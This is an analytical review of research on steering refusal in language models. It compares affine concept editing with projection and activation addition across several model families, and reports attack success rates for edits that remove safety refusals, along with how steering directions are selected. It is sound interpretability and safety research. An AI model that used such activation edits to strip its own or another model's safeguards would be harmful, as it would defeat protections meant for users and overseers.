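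The curves for ACE lie closer together than those for activation addition. On two sample prompts, Llama 3 8B with ACE answered both at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. With activation addition, it also refused both at α = 1, but at α = 0, where addition makes no edit, it answered only the harmless prompt.

The match is imperfect at α = 0 and α = 1, the two settings that the derivation singles out. Marshall and colleagues describe Llama 3 8B as nearly perfectly standardized only at α of about −0.5 and 1.5. These settings correspond to 4 and 12 in the one-dimensional example, a range twice as wide as the distance between the two means. ACE therefore does not standardize refusal in this model under the strict definition, which requires the full effect at 0 and 1.

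Marshall and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The steering vector may be flawed, or projection may leave some information about refusal in the activations. Using LEACE, a more elaborate erasure method, did not help.

The gap between the ACE curves, like the system-prompt results for Llama 2, suggests that refusal also depends on something other than the component along r. In Llama 3 8B, this could be another direction that carries information about harm, or the effect of the component along r could depend on context.

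Agreement at the ends of the range is weaker evidence because a probability cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the two curves will meet at the extremes whenever the edit is strong enough to override everything else. Addition can do this too, as the sample prompts at α = 1 show. The middle and lower end of the range distinguish the methods better, because there the model can still refuse a harmful prompt at a setting where it answers a harmless one.

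The choice of layer adds some uncertainty to the size of the gap between the methods. Marshall and colleagues chose the layer by inspecting results, whereas Arditi and colleagues used scores on held-out prompts. Inspection tends to favor layers where the method under study happens to look good. Addition might work better at another layer, and ACE might do worse on new prompts. Neither possibility would invalidate the algebra, but either could lead a replication to find a smaller gap.

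### The other nine models

Marshall and colleagues also tested nine other models, and they report most of those results only as plots in an appendix. Readers can compare the shapes of the curves but can't easily estimate ACE's average advantage from them.

No method controlled refusal well in some models. A better reference point could not have helped there, because it changes only the level to which the edit moves the component. If moving the component has little effect on refusal at any level, the difference in means at that layer doesn't control refusal well in that model. The layer may have been wrong, or refusal in that model may depend on other information.

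Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may be harder to control in this way. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports steering such models at the template markers. With the original reasoning held fixed, steering reversed up to 39% of refusals using a direction taken at the end of the request, and up to 43% using one taken at the end of the reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised compliance under steering to 70%, still below what is typical for ordinary chat models. The original reasoning had apparently reinforced the refusal, so text the model has already written is another influence that setting one component may not remove.

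### Testing the offset alone

The Llama 3 8B experiment mainly shows that setting the component along the refusal direction works better than adding to it. Testing the affine claim requires comparing setting the component to zero with setting it to its mean on harmless prompts. A comparison of ACE with the procedure of Arditi and colleagues would not isolate this difference, because the two methods also edit different numbers of layers, as *COSMIC* (2025) points out.

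Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, ran a more controlled comparison on eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Using the same direction at the same layer, they either removed the activation's component along that direction or replaced it with the harmless mean's component, as ACE does at α = 0. They repeated the comparison with six samples of prompts for computing the means, and tested each edit on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca.

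They edited the final layer, where the effect has an exact formula. After that layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into a score for each possible next token. If u is r rescaled to length one, and v has d entries, projection to zero changes the scores as follows:

scores(v′) = τ [scores(v) − √d cos(v, u) f]

The vector f is a pattern of token scores that depends on u but not on the prompt. The positive number τ doesn't affect which token scores highest. The prompt determines the strength of the effect through cos(v, u), the cosine of the angle between v and u, measured from the origin.

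Final-layer activations tend to point in a shared direction, even for harmless text. If r overlaps with that shared direction, projection to zero will noticeably change the scores on harmless prompts. Dang and Ngo measure this overlap as the size of the cosine between r and the average harmless activation, after rescaling each activation to a common size. Apart from that rescaling, the overlap is

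|α0| ‖r‖ / ‖μ−‖

The overlap is the offset divided by the length of the harmless mean. It was above 0.3 in four of the models and below 0.13 in the other four.

In one high-overlap model, projection to zero led to repetitive, degenerate text on 50% of prompts. Restoring the harmless mean's component kept the rate at or below 4.2% in every sample of prompts. In two other high-overlap models, projection to zero achieved attack success rates of only 34% and 10%. Dang and Ngo's correction, which removes from r the part it shares with the harmless mean, raised these to 63% and 57%, and restoring the harmless component was never significantly worse. The value at which an edit sets the component can therefore matter a great deal in a transformer, although in the other models the correction to r did not significantly change attack success.

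These results support Marshall and colleagues' objection to using the origin as the default level, but they are less favorable to ACE as a way of protecting harmless behavior. Dang and Ngo counted a harmless answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50% similar to the unedited answer. In the three models with the highest overlap, restoring the harmless component rewrote 39 to 46 percentage points more answers than Dang and Ngo's correction did. Their other figures imply that restoring that component preserved at most about one percentage point more answers than projection to zero in any of these models.

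In pairwise comparisons, a judge model rated most rewritten answers no worse than the originals. The exception was one model under the ACE-style edit, for which the judge rated the original better in 28% of cases and the rewritten answer better in 4.5%.

An edit centered on harmless prompts can disturb them because it moves each activation's component along r to the average. These shifts cancel out over the whole set, but most individual activations still move. When r overlaps with the direction shared by all activations, some of the variation along r reflects differences in overall size that are unrelated to refusal, and ACE removes that variation too. *RepIt* (2025), which describes a method for altering refusal on one topic while preserving it on others, recommends ACE because steering relative to safe prompts should help preserve harmless behavior. Dang and Ngo's results suggest that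 researchers need to check this for each model.

Their study does not replicate ACE at a middle layer, as they acknowledge. An edit at the final layer can change which token comes next, but not the earlier processing of the request. At a middle layer, later layers could amplify the edit or compensate for it, and the exact formula no longer holds.

Dang and Ngo also found that judges can disagree almost completely about broken text. On 120 degenerate outputs from one model, the HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% as harmful and Llama Guard 3 labeled 98.3%. Without a filter for such text, Llama Guard 3's scores would have created a false difference of 46 points between two edits. If Llama Guard 2 behaves the same way, some of the successes that Cheng and colleagues reported for subtraction may also have been broken text. Marshall and colleagues' judge assessed only refusal, so a low refusal rate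 at a negative α doesn't show that the answers were coherent.

### From control to computation

The claim that refusal is an affine function can be read modestly, to mean that the origin is a poor zero point for measuring and editing refusal. A stronger reading is that the model computes an affine function of its activations, and the result determines whether it refuses.

Refusal curves like those for Llama 3 8B are equally consistent with a linear and an affine account. Suppose the probability of refusal is a function g(a) of the linear coefficient a. The affine coefficient b equals a − α0, so the same probability is g(b + α0), which is the same curve shifted sideways. The accounts make different predictions only if the linear one also assumes that a = 0 is a normal state without refusal. The cases where projection to zero breaks a model or barely affects refusal count against that assumption.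 Marshall and colleagues' main case of this kind is a recurrent model, not one of the transformers.

The strong reading also requires r to be the direction the model uses, which the results of Cheng and colleagues put in doubt. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that several distinct directions steer safety refusals about equally well. Each direction defines its own affine function, and the model need not compute any of these functions. For refusals in more general contexts, even five directions together did not control refusal reliably.

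*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives a possible reason why simple edits work even though the mechanism is more complicated. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, the researchers found a small core of features shared by different kinds of refusal and many others specific to a style or subject. The choice of steering direction mainly affected how the model refused. On this account, a linear edit produces uniform behavior by overriding differences between the mechanisms. ACE's more even control over refusal is compatible with this explanation, so it isn't enough to show that the underlying computation is affine.

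## When projection to zero produces nonsense: a recurrent model

The clearest failure of projection to zero that Marshall and colleagues report is in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a chat model that is recurrent rather than a transformer. Given the same harmful request, the model produced a string of digits, punctuation and word fragments under projection to zero, but began to comply in fluent English under ACE with α = 0. The ACE formula differs from projection only in restoring the harmless mean's component along r, so Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference in output to that term.

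### How the recurrent model works

The model has 7 billion parameters. According to its model card, *Hermes RWKV v5 7B*, its developers pretrained it on more than a trillion tokens of multilingual text and then fine-tuned it on OpenHermes 2.5, a chat dataset. *Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying architecture.

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and reads from all of them, so the record grows with the text. Eagle instead compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which consists of one matrix for each head. At every token, each head updates its matrix:

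s′ = diag(w) s + m

Here s is the old state, m is the current token's contribution, and w holds learned decay rates between 0 and 1, so older contributions fade. The model also blends each token's activation with the previous token's before it computes m.

Eagle otherwise resembles a transformer, with the same layered structure and residual stream but a recurrent step in place of attention. The refusal direction, the offset and all three edits are therefore defined as before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that many techniques developed for transformers don't directly apply to recurrent models, because it is unclear how to trace causes through state updates. Edits to the residual stream are easier to carry over.

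Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, had already steered this model with contrastive activation addition, using multipliers usually between −3 and 3, and measured its answers to multiple-choice questions. The effect on refusal was smaller than in Llama 2, but positive and negative steering gave consistent results across layers. They also added steering vectors directly to the recurrent state, and the model still wrote fluent stories. Because the model can tolerate moderate edits of this kind, its collapse under projection is more informative.

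### Projection to zero as a setting of ACE

ACE amounts to projection followed by an addition:

v′ = v − proj(v) + (α0 + α)r

Setting α = −α0 removes the last term and leaves v′ = v − proj(v), which is projection to zero. Projection to zero therefore puts every prompt at −α0 on ACE's scale, where the harmless mean is at 0. When α0 is positive, projection overshoots the harmless mean by α0 times the gap between the two means.

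Four pairs of means, all 4 apart, show how much the location of the origin matters:

| Harmless mean | Harmful mean | α0 | Equivalent ACE setting | Effect of projection on the average harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Overshoots the harmless mean by 1.5 gaps |
| 40 | 44 | 10 | −10 | Overshoots the harmless mean by 10 gaps |
| −1 | 3 | −0.25 | 0.25 | Stops a quarter of a gap short of the harmless mean |
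| −10 | −6 | −2.5 | 2.5 | Moves 1.5 gaps beyond the harmful mean |

The first row is the earlier one-dimensional example. In the second row, both means are 34 higher. This does not change r, and adding r has the same effect relative to the two means. But projection to zero now moves the average harmless prompt by ten times the gap between the means. Ten is more than three times the largest multiplier Paulo and colleagues usually used, although their vectors came from different prompts and may have had different lengths.

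Projection can fail in other ways if the offset is negative. In the third row, the origin lies between the two means, so projection moves a harmful prompt only part of the way to the harmless mean and pushes a harmless prompt toward refusal. In the last row, projection moves both kinds of prompt past the harmful mean. If a higher component along r means more refusal, an edit intended to remove refusal would increase it.

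These results follow from the equations. Marshall and colleagues did not report α0 for their ten models or test whether projection works worse in models with larger offsets. Dang and Ngo's final-layer experiment comes closest to such a test. Four of their models had high overlap between r and the harmless mean, and these included all three in which projection produced broken text or barely reduced refusal.

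### Why activations can lie far from the origin

The residual stream is a running sum, so anything the layers add on every prompt stays in the average unless a later layer cancels it. Ordinary training does not require the average to be zero.

Eagle's equations show one way a nonzero average can arise. In the part of each layer that works on one position at a time, the model sets negative values to zero and squares the rest, so the average is positive for any unit that is ever active. The model then multiplies these values by a weight matrix, scales each entry of the result by a factor between 0 and 1, and adds it to the stream. This output will usually have a nonzero average, but it is unknown whether it contributes much to the offset along r in the Hermes model.

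Marshall and colleagues give no distances from the origin, but Dang and Ngo's measurements give some idea of how large the offset could be. Rearranging their overlap formula gives

|α0| = overlap × ‖μ−‖ / ‖r‖

With an overlap of 0.3, the offset is 1.5 if the harmless mean is five times as long as r, and 9 if it is thirty times as long. A modest overlap can thus go with a large offset if the two means are far from the origin but close to each other. (Dang and Ngo rescaled activations before measuring the overlap, so the conversion is approximate.)

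The offset's absolute length is hard to interpret without the length of r. Paulo and colleagues found that activation lengths differed significantly between models and that steering vectors of equal length did not have equal effects, so they left their vectors at their natural length. ACE also uses this length as its unit.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how activation lengths vary in seven transformers. In the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models, lengths at the last prompt token were fairly similar across prompts. These activations therefore lie roughly in a shell around the origin, with few near it. Lengths varied much more in Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to where that model places its normalization layers.

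The offset can be small even when the activations lie on a shell. Two activations of equal length that point in opposite directions average to zero, so the class means could lie near the origin even if no individual activation does. The mean could also lie far from the origin in a direction perpendicular to r, in which case α0 would be zero.

Token position matters too. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation vectors at the first token of a prompt have an unusual range of lengths in Llama and Qwen. Marshall and colleagues measured the harmless mean at the last token but applied ACE at every token. The restored component may therefore be wrong at some positions, although it could still be closer to normal than zero is.

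### Replacing a component with its mean

Researchers face a similar choice when they trace circuits, the sets of model components that carry out a particular task. To test whether an attention head matters, they disable it and observe how performance changes. They can set the head's output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation).

Suppose a head outputs 50 on average and varies between 48 and 52 depending on the prompt. Later layers may rely on receiving about 50. Setting the output to zero removes both the variation and this constant, so a drop in performance could come from either change. Replacing the output with its mean of 50 removes only the variation, which is why many researchers prefer mean ablation.

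Projection to zero is a zero ablation of one component of the residual stream, and ACE with α = 0 is the corresponding mean ablation. The ACE reference set contains only harmless prompts because the goal is to switch refusal off. Averaging over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would put the component halfway between the two means, equivalent to α = 0.5. This would also remove the component's variation across prompts, but the model might still sometimes refuse.

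Mean ablation, which replaces a whole activation with the mean, may also produce a state that the model never reaches on real text, because the average of points on a shell lies inside the shell. ACE avoids most of this problem by replacing only the component along r. But if harmless prompts fall into two separate groups along r, the new component could still lie between them, at a value that rarely occurs.

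### Normalization makes the origin special

There is an important counterargument to treating the origin as just another point. Before each part of a layer reads from the residual stream, a normalization step rescales the activation. In its simplest form, this is

norm(v) = √d v / ‖v‖

where d is the number of entries in v. Learned scaling of individual entries follows. An activation v and its double, 2v, give the same result, whereas v and v + c generally do not. The rescaling therefore has a fixed center, at the origin. Eagle uses a variant that first subtracts the average of the activation's own entries, which is different from centering over prompts, but it too ignores the overall scale. Paulo and colleagues note that recurrent models of this kind share with modern transformers the practice of normalizing the input to each block.

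The origin therefore has a special role in the architecture, but a model that is willing to answer can still normally have a nonzero component along r.

Normalization after projection also magnifies the rest of the activation. If θ is the angle between v and r, removing the component along r leaves a vector of length ‖v‖ sin θ, so returning it to the standard length multiplies what remains by 1/sin θ. This factor is about 1.05 for a cosine of 0.3 and 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9. A model whose activations are very long and nearly perpendicular to r could therefore have a large offset but a small magnification. The offset measures how far the component moves relative to the class gap, but it does not determine the damage by itself.

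Addition changes length as well as direction:

‖v + αr‖² = ‖v‖² + 2α(r·v) + α²‖r‖²

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (6, 8) has length 10. Subtracting r reduces the length to 8.1, ACE with α = 0 reduces it to 6.3, and projection to zero reduces it to 4.5. Projection to zero always leaves the shortest vector of all edits that change only the component along r.

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of an activation's angle and length in experiments on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers identified these concepts about as well from activations rescaled to length one as from the original activations, but performed near chance when given only the length. The concepts therefore appear to be encoded mainly in the angle, measured from the origin.

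Length still affected how well the models generated text. In one test, the researchers rotated each activation until its cosine with the steering direction was 0.7, then varied its length. Making it 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the target concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information. Another possible explanation is that later layers add their outputs to the unnormalized activation in the residual stream, so the same output changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one.

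They show that an edit can reach its intended angle and still damage the text by changing the activation's length. They did not test refusal or projection to zero, so their results do not explain the RWKV failure. Measuring refusal by angle also does not solve the reference-point problem, because projection to zero always produces a cosine of 0, while harmless activations may typically have a different cosine.

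### How much the RWKV case proves

The published evidence is limited. Marshall and colleagues show two edited answers to one harmful prompt. The ACE-edited model remained coherent on that prompt, but they don't show the unedited answer, so readers can't tell whether ACE removed a refusal. They report no rate of incoherent outputs for either edit. Their abstract refers to "models" in which projection produces incoherent text, but they identify only this one.

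They also inspected the activations by hand and concluded that projection was too strong an intervention in the Hermes model, unlike in Llama 2. This supports the offset explanation more directly than the sample text does, because it concerns how far projection moved the activations. However, they give no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the overshoot was.

The two edits may also have covered different numbers of layers. Marshall and colleagues always applied ACE at the output of a single layer. For projection on the Hermes model, they say only that they replicated the method of Arditi and colleagues, which *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes as projecting at every layer. The instructions for the accompanying code, EleutherAI's *Steering Llama 3 (and Llama 2)* (2024), cover edits at one layer or all layers and do not mention RWKV. If projection covered every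 layer, it also removed the component at layers with different harmless means, and the damage could have accumulated.

Experiments on diffusion language models suggest how much this could matter. These models start from masked tokens and fill them in over repeated passes, rather than writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) reports the results of projecting the refusal direction to zero at every layer, token position and pass in three such models. In the two LLaDA models, the refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, fell from 97% to 0% and from 98% to 7%, and the sample answers were readable. The third model refused only 26% of the requests before the edit and 16% after.

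Projecting at every layer thus does not always produce nonsense, even in models that do not generate text left to right. In one LLaDA model, however, projecting only at the layer the vector came from had just part of the full effect on safety scores, while projecting at a band of middle and later layers had most of it. The number of edited layers can change the strength of projection considerably, so it is a serious confound in the RWKV comparison.

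Shnaidman and colleagues also applied a LLaDA vector at every layer of Llama 3 8B, where it had no measurable effect on refusal or safety scores. This suggests that removing a direction at every layer does little if the model doesn't depend on the component of its activations along that direction. But none of these experiments used ACE, measured an offset or tested coherence. One of the LLaDA answers shown is fluent but largely unrelated to the request.

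The choice of vector may also matter. Arditi and colleagues filtered out vectors whose projection disturbed harmless prompts, but Marshall and colleagues do not mention doing so. A vector from another layer of the Hermes model might have had a smaller offset, and projecting it out might have left the output coherent. The failure shows that projection can be destructive for a particular vector, but not that it would be for every refusal direction in the model.

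Recurrence could also have made a misplaced zero more harmful. Suppose projection changes one entry of every token's contribution to the state by the same amount e. With a decay rate of w, the accumulated change approaches

e + we + w²e + … = e/(1 − w)

For w = 0.99, this is 100e. An attention head averages over tokens, so the same constant error would remain e. Ordinary contributions to the state also accumulate, but those that vary in sign partly cancel, so the constant error could become a growing share of the state. Eagle normalizes what each head reads from the state, which limits the total size but not that share. No one has tested this explanation. If it is right, a transformer with the same offset might have produced more coherent text.

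A direct test would use one layer and one vector, and gradually lower the ACE setting from 0 to −α0 while measuring coherence on many harmful and harmless prompts. At −α0, ACE and projection to zero are the same edit. If the text broke down along the way, the overshoot alone would be enough to cause the failure. If the text remained coherent, the nonsense in the published example probably came from editing more layers.

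## COSMIC: linear and affine editing compared across model families

The RWKV example compares projection to zero with ACE in one recurrent model on one prompt. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compares linear and affine editing in eight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Its "linear concept editing" uses the same two operations as Arditi and colleagues, projecting to zero to remove refusal and adding r to induce it. Its affine editing uses ACE, with α = 0 to remove refusal and α = 1 to induce it. Neither approach was better in every case. Siu, Crispino and colleagues suggested that some models represent refusal linearly while others have an affine or nonlinear structure.

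COSMIC compares linear and affine editing, but its main aim is to choose the refusal direction automatically. The selection procedure, also called COSMIC, picks a separate vector for each editing method, which greatly affects what the comparison can show.

### Choosing a direction by internal similarity

Arditi and colleagues scored candidate vectors by the probability of the tokens that usually open a refusal. Siu and colleagues object that this requires knowing those tokens in advance, and that a word such as "I" can open an acceptance as easily as a refusal. Marshall and colleagues chose their vectors by inspection, which is slow and hard to reproduce. COSMIC instead checks whether an edit makes the model's activations on one kind of prompt resemble its activations on the other kind.

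The candidates are the differences in means at every layer and at each of the last five template positions. The procedure first finds the tenth of the layers where the harmful and harmless averages have the lowest cosine similarity, on the assumption that refusal is most distinct there. For each candidate, it then records four average activations at those layers, at the first output token:

- a: harmless prompts, no edit
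- a₊: harmless prompts, refusal induced
- b: harmful prompts, no edit
- b₋: harmful prompts, refusal removed

The candidate's score is

cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

The first term is 1 if inducing refusal makes the model's internal representations of harmless prompts match those of harmful ones. The second is 1 if removing refusal makes the representations of harmful prompts match those of harmless ones. The procedure keeps the candidate with the highest sum of the two terms.

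Siu and colleagues also apply three filters. As in the earlier work, they drop vectors from the last fifth of the layers and vectors that change the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts too much. The third filter drops vectors from the final template position if they come from later layers than those where the other four positions typically score best. An edit at the final position comes immediately before the first output token, so it can change the recorded activations strongly without affecting refusal.

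The method never has to recognize a refusal. COSMIC describes it as entirely independent of model outputs, which is slightly too strong because its filter uses next-token probabilities. In ordinary conditions, the method's vectors generally performed about as well as vectors chosen using refusal tokens, and sometimes worse.

### Test design and results

Siu and colleagues took harmful prompts from four public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca. They used 180 prompts of each kind to compute the means, 100 of each to choose among candidates and 512 of each to test the edits. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses to harmful prompts and phrase matching to count refusals of harmless ones. With 512 prompts, the standard error of each rate is at most 2.2 percentage points.

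The figures below come from a stress test of the selection procedure, in which the researchers added a system prompt ordering the model to answer every request with the same refusal sentence. Selection by refusal tokens fails here because all the answers are refusals. The system prompt applied only to the 100 validation prompts of each kind. The means, and therefore the candidate vectors, came from ordinary prompts, and the final tests used no system prompt.

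| Model | ASR, linear | ASR, ACE | Induced refusal, linear | Induced refusal, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 78% | 46% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 81% | 76% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 78% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0% | 53% | 3% | 76% |

The linear ASRs differ from those in the ordinary runs by at most 2 points, and the ACE ASRs are identical. COSMIC chose the same layer and token position as in the ordinary run in ten of the twelve cases, including all six for ACE.

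The induced-refusal rates also match for ACE, and for linear editing they are within 6 points in five models. But in Llama-3.1-70B, the linear rate was 24 points lower than in the ordinary run. This is hard to understand. COSMIC had chosen the same position and layer, and the training prompts were the same, so the vector should have been identical. The test prompts hadn't changed either. Siu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the 16-point lead of linear editing over ACE in that cell may not mean much.

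Linear editing removed refusal more often than ACE in both Qwen models and Llama-3.1-70B, and ACE removed it more often in the other three. When inducing refusal, the two methods differed by at most 2 points in three models, and ACE was clearly better in Qwen2.5-7B, where it had been worse at removing refusal. In the two largest models, removing refusal was much easier than inducing it. Siu and colleagues take this as a sign that large models may represent refusal differently.

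### Are some models linear and others affine?

On Qwen2.5-72B, ACE's success rate was 32 points lower than that of projection to zero. If the model were linear, meaning that a zero component along r was an ordinary absence of refusal, harmless prompts would have an average coefficient near zero. ACE at α = 0 would then be almost the same edit as projection to zero with the same vector and layer, and the two should have similar success rates. Either the offset in this model is not small, or the difference has nothing to do with the offset.

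A large positive offset could even favor projection on this test, because ASR on harmful prompts does not penalize an edit for overshooting the harmless level. A harmless mean far from the origin could therefore make a model look "linear" in the table. Some of the extra successes might also be broken text, which Llama Guard 3 labeled as harmful in Dang and Ngo's test. But widespread collapse is unlikely, because Siu and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods on reasoning benchmarks.

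The two edits differed not only in their target level but also in where they acted, since projection acted at every layer and ACE at only one. In all eight models, COSMIC also chose vectors from different layers for the two methods. Because more than one direction can control safety refusals, the two methods may have edited different features.

The Llama-3.1-8B results suggest how much the choice of vector alone can matter. Linear editing reached 63% with one vector and 84% with another, which came from a run in which the model refused all the training prompts. ACE also reached 84%, so it appears far better than linear editing only when compared with the first vector.

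In the induced-refusal columns, both edits act at a single layer and move the average harmless prompt to the harmful mean, whatever the offset. The two methods still differ by 19 points in Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of vector and layer can evidently produce a gap that large, perhaps with some help from ACE evening out differences between prompts. The ASR gaps in Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen models could have similar causes, along with the difference in the number of edited layers.

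The Gemma models provide better evidence that the offset matters. Siu and colleagues also paired ACE with the older selection method based on refusal tokens. In Gemma-7B, this method selected the same layer and position for both types of editing. In Gemma-2-9B, it selected the same layer and position for ACE that COSMIC had selected for linear editing. Linear and affine edits therefore used the same vector within each model, and Siu and colleagues report that affine editing removed refusal more effectively in both. ACE edited only one layer, so its advantage did not come from intervening more often.

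Dang and Ngo also saw projection fail in Gemma-2-9B, where applying it at the final layer produced degenerate text on half the prompts. An offset would explain both results. It is unclear whether projection failed in the COSMIC test because of its target at the chosen layer, or because it also removed the component at layers where r was never measured.

Models differ in the size of the offset, so they don't need to be sorted into two kinds. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) points to one possible source of the offset. The outputs of the feedforward networks in each layer generally aligned with the refusal direction to about the same degree on harmful and harmless prompts. The paper calls this constant contribution a "tonic refusal signal." Several attention heads, by contrast, aligned with the direction on harmful prompts and shifted toward zero or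 negative values on harmless ones.

If such contributions do not cancel, they give harmless prompts a positive component along r, whose size could vary between models. Calling this component "refusal" may be misleading, because on the affine account a contribution that is the same for every prompt belongs to the reference point and need not make the model more likely to refuse.

### The Gemma-2-27B result

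The largest gap in the table is for Gemma-2-27B, where linear editing failed and ACE removed refusal on about half the harmful prompts (an ASR of 53%). This result is inconsistent with the paper's limitations section, where ACE is described as able to induce refusal in this model but not remove it. That description doesn't fit linear editing either, because linear editing could neither induce nor remove refusal.

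The linear result is probably weak evidence about linear editing. Siu and colleagues list the vector as coming from layer 0, at one of the template markers. If layer 0 means the input to the first layer, as their conventions suggest, the residual stream at that position holds only the learned vector for the marker, which is the same for every prompt. The harmful and harmless means should therefore be equal, and r should be zero apart from rounding errors.

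Editing along such a vector would leave the model almost unchanged, which fits the rates of 0% and 3%. Selection by refusal tokens found no acceptable vector for linear editing in this model. So the table doesn't contain a meaningful linear result for Gemma-2-27B, and the 53-point difference should not count as evidence for an affine representation.

### Steering weakly aligned models toward refusal

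Siu and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in five models that had largely lost it. Three were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, edited with ACE to remove refusal. The other two were public versions of Llama 3.1 8B that outside developers had fine-tuned to comply. The researchers used COSMIC to choose a new direction in each model, then applied ACE at α = 1, 2 and 3.

At α = 1, attack success fell by 10–20%, with little effect on false refusals. It did not keep falling at higher α, and Siu and colleagues report a non-monotonic response in all five models. One of the fine-tuned models became safer at α = 1 but returned to roughly its original level of harmful compliance at α = 2. Gemma-2-9B showed more harmful compliance at α = 2 and 3 than without steering, and it also refused fewer harmless prompts.

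This counts against both the linear and affine accounts of refusal. In both, refusal increases with the coefficient along r, and only the zero point differs. Moving the zero point can't make a rising curve turn downward. Siu and colleagues conclude that either neither function describes refusal well, or the difference in means misses the direction that matters.

Even the improvement at α = 1 is hard to interpret. ACE at α = 1 sets each prompt's component along the refusal direction to the average for harmful prompts, and a weakly aligned model answers most of those prompts. The edit therefore leaves the average harmful prompt's component unchanged and moves harmless prompts to a level at which this model usually complies. That would explain why false refusals barely rose.

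The fall in attack success must have come from something else, perhaps from raising the component in prompts where it was below average, or editing token positions where it is normally lower. The first setting that pushes the average harmful prompt toward refusal is α = 2, where the results became erratic.

The choice of direction is also a problem in the three ACE-edited models, because the first edit gives every prompt the same component along the original vector at the edited layer. If that edit stayed in place, a new difference in means taken just after it would be perpendicular to the original vector. Steering along the remaining difference is a weaker test of the original refusal direction than the same experiment in an unedited model.

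A response that rises and then falls is also possible when everything inside the model is linear, because next tokens compete with one another. Suppose a compliant opening, a refusing opening and a punctuation mark start with scores of 2, 0 and −4, and each unit of α adds 0, 2 and 4 to them. Converting the scores into probabilities gives:

| α | Comply | Refuse | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | less than 1% |
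| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | less than 1% | 12% | 88% |

All three scores change at constant rates, yet refusal becomes more likely and then less likely. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that the probabilities of most individual tokens also rise and then fall in a simplified model. The probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising in their theorem, but there, unlike in my example above, the tokens that steering favors most belong to that concept.

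 Experiments on eleven language models mostly matched the theory, with exceptions where punctuation took over and the output degenerated.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also showed what happens at extreme settings. Because of normalization, the prompt's own contribution becomes negligible once αr is much larger than everything else:

norm(v + αr) → norm(r) as α → ∞

The output then depends only on r. Settings of 2 and 3 may be far from this limit, but they place activations one and two gaps beyond the harmful mean, respectively, where they may rarely fall otherwise.

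Incoherent output could explain the strange result in Gemma-2-9B. If Siu and colleagues used the same judges as in their main test, Llama Guard 3 might label degenerate answers as harmful, while phrase matching would find no refusal in them. Measured attack success would then rise and measured false refusals would fall, as they did. Steering also degraded text in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), where coherence fell steadily as the steering coefficient grew, while the expression of most personality traits rose at small coefficients and then declined.

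Stronger steering does not always reverse refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, refusals of harmful and benign prompts both rose with α and then leveled off. They leveled off at lower strengths with directions for safety refusals than with directions for missing abilities or unclear requests. The reversals in *COSMIC* may therefore be specific to weakly aligned models, or to the vectors that remain in them. Counting incoherent answers at each setting would show how much of the effect is real.

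### Cosine similarity depends on the origin

COSMIC uses cosine similarity both to choose layers and to score candidates. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin, so moving the origin changes it. Siu and colleagues are therefore mistaken that it works "without requiring an origin-dependent frame" and so suits linear and affine accounts equally, which is part of their defense of the measure.

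For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, which makes them look almost identical. Subtracting (10, 0) from both gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The distance between the two activations is 2 before and after the subtraction.

For two means of equal length L, the relationship is exact:

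cos(μ+, μ−) = 1 − ‖r‖²/(2L²)

If the harmful and harmless means are each five times as long as their difference r, their cosine similarity is 0.98. If they are thirty times as long, it is 0.9994. A very high cosine therefore shows that the gap between the means is small compared with their distance from the origin. It doesn't show that the gap has little effect on the model, or that harmful and harmless prompts overlap.

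Gemma-2-27B had an abnormally high cosine similarity between its activations on the two kinds of prompt, and Siu and colleagues suggest that this could make a good refusal direction extremely hard to extract. ACE nevertheless found a vector that worked fairly well in both directions. The high cosine may have caused a different problem by giving useless vectors high scores. An edit that does nothing leaves a₊ = a and b₋ = b, so its score is twice the original cosine between a and b. For the two activations above, that is 1.96 out of 2. This may be why a vector from layer 0 scored highest.

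Measuring the score from the midpoint between a and b would separate the candidates far better. An edit that does nothing would score −2, while a perfect one would still score 2. The same correction would not help choose layers, because two means always have a cosine of −1 when measured from their own midpoint. For that step, researchers could compare the gap between the means with the spread of activations around them.

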